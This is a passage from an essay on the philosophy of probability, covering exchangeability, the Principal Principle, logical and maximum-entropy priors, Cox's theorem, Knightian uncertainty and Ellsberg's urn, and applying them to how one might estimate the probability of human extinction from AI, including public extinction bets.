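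The result depends on how one measures error. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of 1.0 in either case, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. Defenders of the argument reply that unsquared gaps reward exaggeration. A person who is 60% confident of rain would expect a smaller error from claiming 100%, since the expected gap falls from 0.48 to 0.40. Most versions of the argument now use only measures by which people with coherent credences expect their own numbers to have the smallest error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains. A critic can answer that this requirement already favours coherent credences, so the argument assumes part of what it sets out to prove. This objection has some force, but the requirement is attractive independently of the argument, because a measure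 of accuracy that encourages people to misstate their beliefs seems a poor one.

Accuracy can also conflict with evidence. The only coherent credences that are more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6 in both kinds of weather put rain between about 49% and 51%. Suppose the person knows from a reliable source that the chance of rain is 60%. It is then sensible to keep 0.6 for rain and lower the credence in dry weather to 0.4, but the table shows that this gives a larger error if the day is dry. Meacham traces worries about accuracy and evidence to a 2012 paper by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, and doubts that accuracy alone can explain why people should follow their evidence. The argument does give a reason to be coherent that doesn't involve bookmakers, but it doesn't favour 0.5 and 0.5 over 0.99 and 0.01, because each pair is more accurate in one kind of weather.

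### Learning from frequencies without chances

Someone who believes in chances can use 700 successes in 1,000 trials to estimate the unknown chance of success. De Finetti held that probabilities are personal and chances don't exist, so he had to explain differently why those trials should make anyone expect success next time. His explanation relied on a condition called exchangeability.

A person regards a series of trials as exchangeable if their credence in any run of results depends only on how many successes it contains and not on the order. Take a drawing pin that can land point up or on its side. Before two throws, somebody might have these credences:

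- up, then up: 1/3
- up, then side: 1/6
- side, then up: 1/6
- side, then side: 1/3

The two mixed results have equal credences, so the throws are exchangeable for this person. Their credence that the first throw lands up is 1/3 (up both times) plus 1/6 (up, then down), or 1/2. Once they see it land up, their credence that the second will do the same is 1/3 divided by 1/2, which is 2/3. They have learned from experience using only credences about throws, without any credence about an underlying chance of the pin landing up.

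De Finetti proved that this holds in general. If a person regards a series that could continue forever as exchangeable, their credence in a particular run with k successes in n trials equals a weighted average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the values of θ from 0 to 1. A believer in chances would read θ as the pin's unknown chance of landing up, and the weights as credences about that chance. For de Finetti, θ was the long-run frequency, and the chance was a convenient fiction. Both interpretations give the same predictions. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, credits exchangeability with linking frequency and degree of belief, without which few statisticians would have taken the subjective theory seriously.

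The theorem also explains how people with different opinions can come to agree. Suppose the person above gives every value of θ equal weight, while a friend starts out 90% confident that the pin will land up, a view held about as firmly as ten earlier throws would justify. After 7 ups in 10 throws, their credences for the next throw are 67% and 80%. After 700 ups in 1,000, they are 70.0% and 70.2%. But agreement isn't guaranteed, because someone who was certain from the start that the throws were independent, with a 50% probability each time, would still say 50% after the 700 ups and would be coherent. Exchangeability is also a judgment, and it would be a bad one if the pin bent a little each time it landed.

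Many Bayesians include chances in their theory as well as credences. Lewis did, and in 1980 he proposed a rule connecting the two, which he called the Principal Principle. If a person knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no evidence beyond what the chance already reflects, their credence in the event should be x. The person who peeked at the covered coin has such further evidence and should ignore the 50%. Pettigrew, in *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle*, derives both this rule and coherence from the aim of accuracy, which would answer part of the worry about evidence.

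Under the rule, a person who doesn't know the chance should average the possible values, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Two people can therefore have the same credence for different reasons. One might be sure the chance of some disaster is 10%. The other might be 90% confident that the chance is 1% and 10% confident that it is 91%, which also averages to 10%. If research then rules out the 91% figure, the second person's credence drops to 1%, while the first person's stays at 10%.

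Neither result settles what credence to have in extinction caused by AI. Exchangeability helps people who can observe a long series of similar cases, but a first catastrophe of its kind has no such series. People also lack the knowledge about its chance that they would need to apply the Principal Principle.

### A ticket that nobody can cash

Extinction is also a problem for the idea that betting prices measure credences. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, whether their credence in extinction is 1% or 90%, because nobody could collect on it. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth the full dollar to everyone if the buyer pays only on the settlement date, since it loses only if nobody has a use for money. If these prices of $0 and $1 measured credences, everyone would be certain of survival. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy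 of probability*, stresses that de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that people can verify. Extinction is an awkward case for him because people could confirm that it hadn't happened but never that it had.

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. A pessimist receives $100 now and repays $125 on an agreed date if humanity survives. If p is the pessimist's credence in extinction before that date, they expect to repay $125 × (1 − p). Ignoring interest, they break even when this equals $100, which happens when p is 20%. A pessimist whose credence is above 20% should accept the bet, and an optimist whose credence is below 20% should be glad to offer it.

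The 20% holds only if the pessimist values a dollar later as much as a dollar now. If the bet lasts four years and they value later dollars 2% less for each year of delay, they break even at about 13%. A pessimist who puts the $100 in a drawer gains nothing if the world ends and loses $25 if it doesn't, so only someone who will spend the money in time has a reason to take the bet. A bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so anyone who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.7% a year after inflation would do better there, whatever their credence.

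Even in ordinary bets, the price someone will pay depends on how much they value money in each outcome as well as on what they believe. Suppose a market trader is 50% confident of rain, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she sells nothing. She would pay about 67 cents for a small ticket that returns $1 if it rains, but only 33 cents for one that returns $1 if it stays dry. The prices add up to $1, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her, but neither price matches her credence of 50%. Extinction is an extreme case because it makes money worthless.

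In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then (Caplan, 2017).

Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even at a 50% probability of doom. That figure shouldn't be read as Yudkowsky's credence, because he explained in the comments that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a match played by the Go program AlphaGo and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%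 a year, the rate at which $100 doubles by 2030. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity. Other commenters wondered whether a man who expected the world to end was a good credit risk, and whether anyone would remember to pay.

Greg Colbourn has since accepted two bets of the same kind. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* describes one, with an optimist who puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. The optimist's €10,000 went to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. The other is with Caplan, who announced it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026).

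| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if humanity survives, before inflation | Break-even credence, ignoring interest | Real interest rate with the same return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 50% | 5.5% a year |
| Colbourn's bet of 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 50% | about 20% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | 50% | at least 19% a year |

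The break-even credence is the same in every row, but Colbourn's bets are better evidence of what he believes. People borrow at 5.5% for ordinary reasons. Paying 20% is harder to explain unless the borrower thinks he may well never have to repay, or cares a good deal about the publicity or the cause.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years. It is much weaker against someone who puts the probability at 20%, because they would still have an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, and repaying a large debt would hurt far more than the extra spending had pleased them. They might also prefer to spend their money on preventing the disaster.

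Savage's method of comparing two prospects can measure a person's credence without a payout. Suppose a person could permanently remove either the risk that AI kills everyone by 2050 or the risk from a device with a known 5% chance of killing everyone by the same date. Their credence in the AI disaster is above 5% if they would remove the AI risk, and below 5% if they would remove the device. The outcome is equally bad in both cases, so the choice doesn't depend on how much the person values money. The method's weakness is that the choice is imaginary, so people lose nothing by answering carelessly or insincerely.

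### Whether anything goes

Coherence alone would allow someone to be 99% confident that humanity will die out next year. Berkovitz quotes Hájek's complaint that de Finetti-style Bayesianism permits states of belief "that we would normally call crazy". The statistician R. A. Fisher thought that such probabilities measured "merely psychological tendencies" and were useless to science. Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti report that physicists and forensic scientists, among others, share the suspicion that this view allows any opinion at all. A court, for example, wants to know what the evidence shows about a defendant, not just whether an expert's credences add up to 1.

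Some Bayesians answer by comparing coherence with logical consistency. Logic doesn't determine which premises to believe, but nobody concludes that all premises are equally good. People who hold consistent but silly views are wrong for other reasons, such as ignoring what they have seen. Berkovitz argues that de Finetti took a similar view of credences. A probability always involves personal judgment, but that judgment should be rigorous and use all the available information. On this reading, de Finetti would have criticised the person who is 99% sure of doom next year, and would have asked what evidence led them to that belief.

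Bayesians who want stricter rules can also adopt the Principal Principle, under which someone who knows that a die is fair may not be 99% confident of a six. With plenty of data, people who start with very different probabilities usually end up with similar ones, as the two friends did with the drawing pin. These answers seem sufficient for dice, drawing pins, football and the weather, where people with eccentric opinions soon lose money or embarrass themselves.

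Someone estimating the probability of extinction has no known chance to work from and no series of outcomes to gradually correct a bad starting point. If one careful person arrives at 1% and another at 60% after reading the same research, de Finetti's advice to use all the information doesn't settle the disagreement, because both have tried to follow it. They can still examine each other's reasons, and one may find an overlooked fact or a step that doesn't follow. If neither does, both are rational by de Finetti's standards, and he would have denied that there is a correct figure that either has missed.

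## The view that information fixes one correct degree of belief

The economist John Maynard Keynes and the physicist E. T. Jaynes held that a body of information justifies a particular degree of belief, which is the same for everyone who has that information. They didn't think of probability as a property of the event or as a matter of personal opinion. If two people studied the same research and put the probability of extinction at 1% and 60%, Keynes and Jaynes would have said that at least one estimate is wrong.

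### Keynes's logical relation

Keynes (1921), in *The Meaning of Probability*, the first chapter of his treatise on the subject, described probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion. He compared it to distance. A claim has to be probable relative to some evidence, just as a town has to be three miles from somewhere. New evidence gives the claim a new probability relative to that evidence, but its probability relative to the old evidence doesn't change.

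Keynes accepted that probability is subjective in one way, since people have different evidence. But he insisted that once the evidence is fixed, what is probable is not "subject to human caprice". When people say that Darwin gave good grounds for believing in natural selection, they mean that his evidence really supports his conclusion, as the premises of a proof do but less conclusively, and not just that they feel inclined to agree with him.

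Ramsey argued in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that if probability is a logical relation, it should be easiest to see between the simplest statements. Yet nobody can say what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue". People agree that a tossed coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but they can't say exactly what evidence that figure is relative to. Ramsey compared this to a world where everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether an object was round or square. He thought that people actually estimate the probability one statement gives to another by imagining that they know only the first and asking how confident they would then be of the second.

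Ramsey also noticed that Keynes sometimes made probability depend on how well people can reason. This was tempting because, on a purely logical theory, 10% would be the wrong probability that the 98,765th digit of pi is zero, since logic already settles the digit. But if the relation depends on human abilities, it isn't purely logical.

Evidence may still support one conclusion more than another despite these objections, but Keynes's followers needed a way to calculate that support because they couldn't rely on everyone seeing it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the most thorough attempt to provide one. If each of three balls is either red or not, there are eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally probable, seeing that the first ball is red leaves the probability that the third is red at 1/2, so nobody could learn from experience. Carnap instead gave equal probability to there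 being zero, one, two or three red balls, and divided each of those probabilities equally among the combinations with that number of red balls. Seeing that the first ball is red then raises the probability that the third is red to 2/3.

This seems more reasonable, but many other weightings also allow people to learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap later accepted a range of them, which differ in how much evidence it takes to change someone's mind. Critics objected that any choice from the range is arbitrary, which is a serious problem for a theory that was supposed to be part of logic.

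### Jaynes and the mind projection fallacy

Jaynes regarded probability theory as an extension of ordinary logic to cases where the information doesn't settle the answer. His 1990 essay *Probability Theory as Logic* gives the example of someone who hears raindrops on the window and infers that there are clouds overhead. The sound makes clouds very probable, although it doesn't cause them. Propensity theories had trouble with this kind of inference in the case of the medical test, but it causes no difficulty if probabilities describe what one piece of information implies about another.

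Jaynes also argued that people usually want to know about the particular case they face. Suppose the probability of at least eight successes in ten trials is 46%, but the first six trials produce only three successes, so reaching eight is now impossible. The 46% may still be correct as a long-run frequency, but it doesn't help predict how these ten trials will end.

Jaynes, who named the mind projection fallacy, described two forms of it. In the first, people mistake something they imagined for something real, as when they invented gods to explain the weather. In the second, they don't know what causes an event and conclude that nothing does. Jaynes argued that the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics is an example of the second form, because no experiment can show that an event has no cause, only that nobody has found one.

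The charge is convincing for coins and cards, but more doubtful for atoms. Failing to find a cause for an atom's decay doesn't settle whether a hidden one exists. Someone can believe that radium atoms have real chances of decaying and still agree with Jaynes about coins, elections and extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky restated Jaynes's view for a general audience in *Probability is in the Mind*. He imagines someone who knows that a coin is biased but not which way. On the frequency view, the probability of heads could be anything except 50%. Yudkowsky says it is 50%, because the person has no more reason to expect heads than tails. A robot with sharp eyes might watch the same flip and predict the result with 90% accuracy. Yudkowsky writes that there is "no 'real probability'" for them to disagree about, since they have different information.

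Another of his examples uses four cards, the aces and twos of hearts and spades. A player draws two of them.

- If the player truthfully answers yes to "Do you have at least one ace?", the probability of two aces is 1/5, because five of the six possible hands remain.
- If the player truthfully answers yes to "Do you have the ace of spades?", it is 1/3, because only three hands remain.

A player holding the ace of spades and the two of hearts would answer yes to both questions. The probability depends on which question the other person asked, so it can't be a property of the cards.

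Yudkowsky calls probability "subjectively objective", meaning that it exists only in minds but people can't choose it. A person who decides to be 90% confident of winning the lottery is no more likely to win, because the calculation is about the lottery balls, not the person's opinions. But someone born with a prior that made them 90% confident would be coherent, and right by their own standards. Yudkowsky answers that everyone else can still judge them to be wrong, and that nobody can judge without a prior.

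This describes well how a disagreement looks to each person in it. But it doesn't establish Jaynes's stronger claim that the same information always calls for the same prior, because the lottery optimist could say the same about everyone else. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes wrote that merely personal probabilities belong to psychology. To replace them, he needed an argument for the rules of probability and a method for choosing priors.

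### Cox's theorem

For the rules, Jaynes relied on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Unlike the Dutch book and accuracy arguments, it makes no use of bets or of distance from the truth. Cox asked how degrees of belief would have to behave in any sensible extension of logic. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, sets out the main assumptions:

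1. A degree of belief is a real number.
2. A person's belief that a claim is false depends only on how strongly they believe that it is true.
3. Their belief in "A and B" depends only on their belief in A and their belief in B given A.

With further technical assumptions, it follows that the degrees of belief are probabilities, though perhaps on an unusual scale. For example, someone could write down the square of every probability, giving heads on a fair coin 0.25, without reasoning any differently from other people.

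Much of the argument depends on the third assumption. Suppose someone's degree of belief is 0.8 that a Mars expedition will launch, 0.6 that it will arrive if it launches, and 0.4 that it will land if it arrives. How strongly should they believe that all three will happen? Jaynes mentions a writer on artificial intelligence who listed the average, the product and the minimum as three popular ways to combine such numbers.

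- **Average.** Combining launch and arrival first gives 0.7, and averaging that with 0.4 gives 0.55. Combining arrival and landing first gives 0.5, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.65. The same claim gets two different numbers.
- **Product.** The answer is 0.192 in either order.
- **Minimum.** The answer is 0.4 in either order. But it would still be 0.4 if the person became certain of the launch.

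Cox showed that if a smooth rule for combining degrees of belief gives the same result however the parts are grouped, it must amount to multiplication on some scale. The rule of taking the minimum isn't smooth enough to qualify, and later versions of the theorem exclude it by requiring that belief in the whole goes up when belief in one of the parts does.

Critics have disputed most of the assumptions. The statistician Glenn Shafer objects to representing belief by a single number and to the assumptions about "not" and "and". Halpern points out that using real numbers means any two beliefs can be compared, so a person must find a Mars landing more credible than a nuclear war, less credible or exactly as credible. Mark Colyvan objects that the theorem assumes every claim is either true or false.

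Halpern's best-known criticism concerns the technical assumptions. In 1999 he constructed a set of beliefs about a finite number of possibilities that satisfies the three assumptions above, with smooth rules for combining beliefs, but can't be turned into probabilities on any scale. This is possible because a finite problem contains only a limited number of beliefs. The argument about grouping applies only to values that occur together, so the rule can behave differently elsewhere. One repair is to suppose that the person also has beliefs about a long series of irrelevant coin tosses, which fill in the missing values. Halpern replies that this brings in events that nobody was interested in. That seems a minor objection, since anyone with beliefs about Mars could also have beliefs about coins. *The Cox Theorem* avoids the problem differently, by starting from best guesses about unknown quantities.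 If someone's best guess of the temperature is 20 degrees Celsius, consistency requires a best guess of 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

The assumption that beliefs are numbers is harder to defend, and people who reject it have no reason to accept Cox's theorem. Accepting the theorem doesn't settle which numbers to use, since credences of 1% and 60% in extinction can both satisfy all of Cox's requirements.

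Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, tries to derive the numbers as well. He doesn't assume that degrees of belief are numbers, and he replaces Cox's requirements with four of his own. Logically equivalent statements must be equally plausible. Introducing a new name for something must not change the plausibility of anything else. Adding irrelevant information must not change it either. Finally, if one claim implies another but not vice versa, the first must be less plausible. Van Horn proves from these requirements that a claim's plausibility is the fraction of possible cases in which it is true, counting only the cases consistent with the information. For the two coins that didn't both land tails, this gives 2/3, as before.

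But this is the same method of counting cases that prevented anyone from learning about the third ball by looking at the first. Van Horn replies that people must include whatever they know about how the balls are connected in the information they start with. He leaves open whether they can always state such knowledge precisely enough, and it is hard to see how they could for a question like extinction from AI.

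### Indifference and maximum entropy

The oldest method for choosing a prior is to give every possibility the same probability when a person knows nothing that favours one over another. Keynes named this the principle of indifference, although he criticised it. Under this principle, a contestant who doesn't know which of three doors hides a prize should give each door a probability of 1/3.

Jaynes extended this to cases where people do know something, using a quantity called entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

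H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

His principle of maximum entropy is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that fit the available information. With no information except a list of possibilities, this gives equal probabilities. Now suppose a machine gives out one, two or three sweets at a time, and a customer knows only that the average is 2.5. Many sets of probabilities fit that average:

| One sweet | Two sweets | Three sweets | Entropy |
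|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.56 |
| 12% | 27% | 62% | 0.90 |

The last row has the highest entropy of all the possibilities. The other two rows rule out one of the outcomes, and the customer has no information that would justify doing so.

The method works only with what Jaynes calls testable information, meaning information that a proposed set of probabilities clearly either fits or doesn't. An average is testable. As an example of untestable information, Jaynes gives a report that a man called Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100. If Jones is wise, the report may well be relevant, but nobody knows how to put it into the equations. Most of the evidence about AI catastrophe consists of arguments, analogies, experiments on present systems and expert opinions, which are more like the report about Jones than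 like an average.

### The cube factory

Indifference also requires a list of possibilities, and the same problem can often be divided in more than one way. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes with edges up to one foot long. What is the probability that the next cube has edges shorter than half a foot?

- If all lengths up to one foot are equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
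- An edge under half a foot means a face under a quarter of a square foot. If all areas up to one square foot are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.
- It also means a volume under an eighth of a cubic foot. If all volumes up to one cubic foot are equally probable, the answer is 1/8.

These are three descriptions of the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one over the others.

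Jaynes replied that people should be indifferent between problems rather than between events, so changing a detail shouldn't change their answer if the problem is essentially the same. He showed that, for a quantity whose scale is completely unknown, this leads to giving equal probability to each doubling. Suppose the cubes have edges between a quarter of a foot and one foot. Then the range from a quarter to a half and the range from a half to one each get probability 1/2, whether one thinks in lengths, areas or volumes.

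This is progress, but it doesn't solve van Fraassen's original problem, where the cubes can be as small as you like. Repeatedly halving one foot produces infinitely many intervals, which can't all have the same probability. If the smallest possible edge is a thousandth of a foot, the rule gives about a 90% probability of an edge under half a foot, instead of 50%. The answer depends on a minimum size that nobody has specified. Jaynes acknowledged that complete ignorance is an idealisation and that in practice people always know something about the scale.

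Physics provides another reason for caution. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. There are four arrangements if we track which particle is in which state, but three if we count only how many particles are in each state. Indifference therefore gives a probability of either 1/4 or 1/3 that both particles are in the first state. Physicists had to learn by experiment that photons behave as if the three arrangements were equally probable, and that electrons can't share a state at all.

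### Knowing nothing about AI

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Alexander adds that nobody is in that position. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time, which is a reason to start with a low probability. But they also know that AI is more likely to be dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts.

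The second part of this is right, but the 50% has the same problem as the cubes. It comes from dividing the future into two possibilities, one where AI destroys the world and one where it doesn't. Someone could as easily use three possibilities, where AI destroys the world, changes it greatly without destroying it, or makes little difference, and arrive at 33%. The method can also produce incoherent credences. A person who knew nothing about AI, pandemics or asteroids would have to give each a 50% probability of being what finally destroys the world. Only one of them can be, so the probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but these add up to 150%.

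Alexander gives a better example in the same essay, in which a process has two groups of outcomes, such as red and black on a roulette wheel, and he has secretly labelled one "heads" and the other "tails". Even for someone who knows nothing about the process, 50% is the right probability for heads, because swapping the labels would leave them with the same problem. "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't destroy the world" can't be swapped this way, because the first is a fairly specific outcome and the second covers everything else that could happen.

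### Counting quiet years

Alexander's remark that the world has lasted a long time suggests using its survival as data. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule of succession for this purpose. Under this rule, if something has happened on all n occasions so far, the probability that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The rule follows from giving equal prior weight to every possible frequency from 0 to 1, as one of the two friends did with the drawing pin.

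To find the probability of m more quiet years after n quiet ones, multiply the probabilities for each year:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves only the first top and the last bottom. The probability that the event happens at some point in those m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1). For human extinction in the next 100 years, the result depends on when the counting starts:

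| Start of the count | Quiet years so far | Probability of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| The origin of our species, about 200,000 years ago | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| The first nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 55% |
| The release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 95% |
| Today | 0 | 99% |

The formula is the same in every row, and nobody disputes that humanity has survived. But one figure is over a thousand times another.

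The last row shows that the high figures come from the prior. With no data, Laplace's rule gives a 50% probability of extinction in the first year and 99% in the first century. This extremely pessimistic prior hardly matters after 200,000 years of survival, but 81 years aren't enough to overcome it. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 10% over a century, and a yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 63%. The probability of surviving 81 years is 92% at the lower risk and 44% at the higher one, so the Bayes factor in favour of the lower risk is only about 2. Two people who began with very different views about the danger since 1945 can therefore still disagree almost as much today, even if both have taken the record into account.

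Jaynes thought that Laplace's prior was often the wrong one. A chemist who finds an unlabelled jar and sees one sample dissolve in water will be nearly sure that the rest would dissolve, but Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. Jaynes derived another prior for people who don't even know whether both outcomes are possible. It puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and it becomes Laplace's prior after one success and one failure. Applying Laplace's rule to extinction is therefore like reasoning as if humanity had already been through two years, surviving one and going extinct in the other.

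Jaynes's own prior has the opposite problem. If an event has never happened, it puts all the weight on a probability of zero, however short the record is. That may be reasonable for the jar, but not for extinction, which people know is possible because it has happened to over 99% of species. An intermediate prior would be better than either, and people would have to choose it using what they know about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI.

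The choice of starting date is another case of the reference class problem. It makes sense to start 200,000 years ago for asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people all along. For nuclear weapons it makes sense to start in 1945, since the long record before that provides very little evidence about their risk. Someone who wants the total risk has to estimate the old and new dangers separately.

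### What survivors can learn from surviving

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the extinction risk from long-standing dangers without choosing a prior. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They asked how high μ could be before humanity's survival so far became too unlikely to believe.

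| Record of survival | Yearly risk | Probability of surviving that long at this risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 10 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, or about 0.7% a century, and probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% a century. The last column gives the probability of the record given the risk, and we need a prior to turn that into a credence about the risk. Almost any reasonable prior supports the first bound, because only someone who began nearly certain of a high risk could still believe in one after odds of a million to one against it. The bound also agrees with other evidence they cite, including how long other mammals and early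 human species lasted and how often mass extinctions occur.

One objection to all reasoning of this kind is that nobody can ever observe that their own species has died out, so people who study the record will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was high or low. If science takes a long time to develop, every species that develops it will have a long history of survival, and some of them will have survived by luck.

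Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection with four models of how a species comes to be able to study its own past. In the simplest, this ability depends on one chance event that is equally likely in any year, such as a mutation that makes language possible. The bias in this model is small, raising the bounds by less than a factor of two even if the event would normally take billions of years. This is because when the risk of extinction is high, the few species that develop science in time must have done so unusually early. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and would normally need a million years to develop science. The few that succeed will typically have a history of only about 1,000 years. Humans have a history of 200,000 years, which is still strong evidence of a low risk.

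Two other models, one in which the chance of the event rises over time and one in which several steps have to happen in order, give similar results unless they make an early start almost impossible. In the fourth model, developing science always takes a fixed time, and the objection succeeds. If it always took 195,000 years, every species that studied its past would have survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years would be evidence about the risk. The paper rejects this model as implausible because biology and culture always involve some luck. That seems right for a strictly fixed time, but the strength of the bound depends on how much the time could vary, which is less clear.

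A similar question arises about the years since 1945, when there were already people who could study the risks. Someone in 1945 who was unsure whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 1% could have predicted that survival until 2026 would favour the lower figure by a factor of about 2. It would be odd if they had to abandon that conclusion just because they survived. Someone who takes their own survival as given would reply that the factor is 1, because anyone who does the calculation has survived in either case. A factor of 2 seems the better answer, since the person in 1945 already existed and could easily have died before 2026. But even with that factor, the years of survival since 1945 are weak evidence, and the years since anyone built a powerful AI system are weaker still.

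## The view that a single number claims too much

Keynes thought that evidence fixes how strongly people should believe a conclusion. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he denied in 1921 that anyone could give a numerical value to the probability of every argument. Many economists and philosophers have agreed with him. Most of them accept that people have degrees of belief about one-off events, and object only to expressing each one as a single number. They would say that someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 12% is claiming more than their evidence supports.

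### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from records. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group. An insurer can make its total loss almost certain by pooling thousands of risks, but a unique event has no similar cases to pool it with. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* recounts one of Knight's examples, in which underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured businesses against a royal coronation not going ahead as scheduled, at premiums Knight thought were almost "pure guesswork".

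Knight also conceded that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act. They turn their opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials", he wrote, and treat it like any other probability. He added that sensible people hardly ever see a case as completely isolated, except perhaps when their whole fortune or their life is at stake. Extinction would be such a case for everyone at once. Knight is therefore a poor authority for the claim that a probability of extinction can't guide decisions.

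Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used "uncertain" in a sense in which roulette isn't uncertain at all, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately so. But he saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or how soon a new invention would become obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote, two and a half years before war broke out. He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. He also thought people could sometimes compare probabilities that they couldn't measure, so he could still have said that a war in Europe was more likely than one between Britain and the United States.

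Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay call this condition radical uncertainty. Their book *Radical Uncertainty* uses Covid-19 as an example. People knew that pandemics were likely, but didn't know enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging in Wuhan in December 2019. King and Kay think that trying to do so leads to "spurious precision". According to *Beyond Positivism*, a review from King's College London, they would prefer people to say "I do not know" more often and to rely less on models and more on narratives, institutions and rules of thumb.

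In the Covid example, people in 2018 knew that the probability was low, though not exactly how low. Anyone offered an even bet then on a new virus emerging in that city in that month would have been wise to bet against it. So the example doesn't quite show that people had no idea of the probability, and their partial knowledge is a reason to give a range rather than to say nothing.

King and Kay include Leonard Savage among their targets. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by Savage's son, replies that his father meant the theory only for "small worlds", where a person can list everything that might happen and how likely it is. Savage wrote that nobody could use the theory to plan a picnic or play chess. But by the mid-1950s, according to Zappia's *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (2026), leading mathematical economists felt able to treat every uncertainty as a risk with known probabilities.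 *De Finetti on Uncertainty* argues that even de Finetti was less strict, because he saw some point in Knight's distinction when sensible people disagree about a probability.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, challenged Savage's theory even for small worlds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that many reasonable people deliberately make choices that don't fit any set of probabilities. His best-known example is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

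| The bet wins if the ball is | Winning balls |
|---|---|
| red | 30 |
| black | 0 to 60 |
| red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| black or yellow | 60 |

Most people choose "red" from the first two bets, and most choose "black or yellow" from the last two. Both times they prefer the bet with a known number of winning balls.

Suppose someone who chooses this way has credences r, b and y in the three colours and wants the best chance of winning. Preferring red to black means r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means b + y > r + y. Subtracting y from both sides gives b > r, which contradicts the first preference. A dislike of financial risk can't explain these choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so even a very cautious person should take whichever bet seems more likely to win.

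Savage himself chose this way when Ellsberg tested him in 1958. The pattern has appeared in many experiments since, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments found it less common than people had assumed. The entry also describes an explanation by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that keeps ordinary probabilities. In everyday life, a person who offers a bet often has an advantage. People may therefore suspect that the urn will contain few black balls if they bet on black, and few yellow ones if they bet on red or yellow. Their credences then change with the bet, which removes the contradiction.

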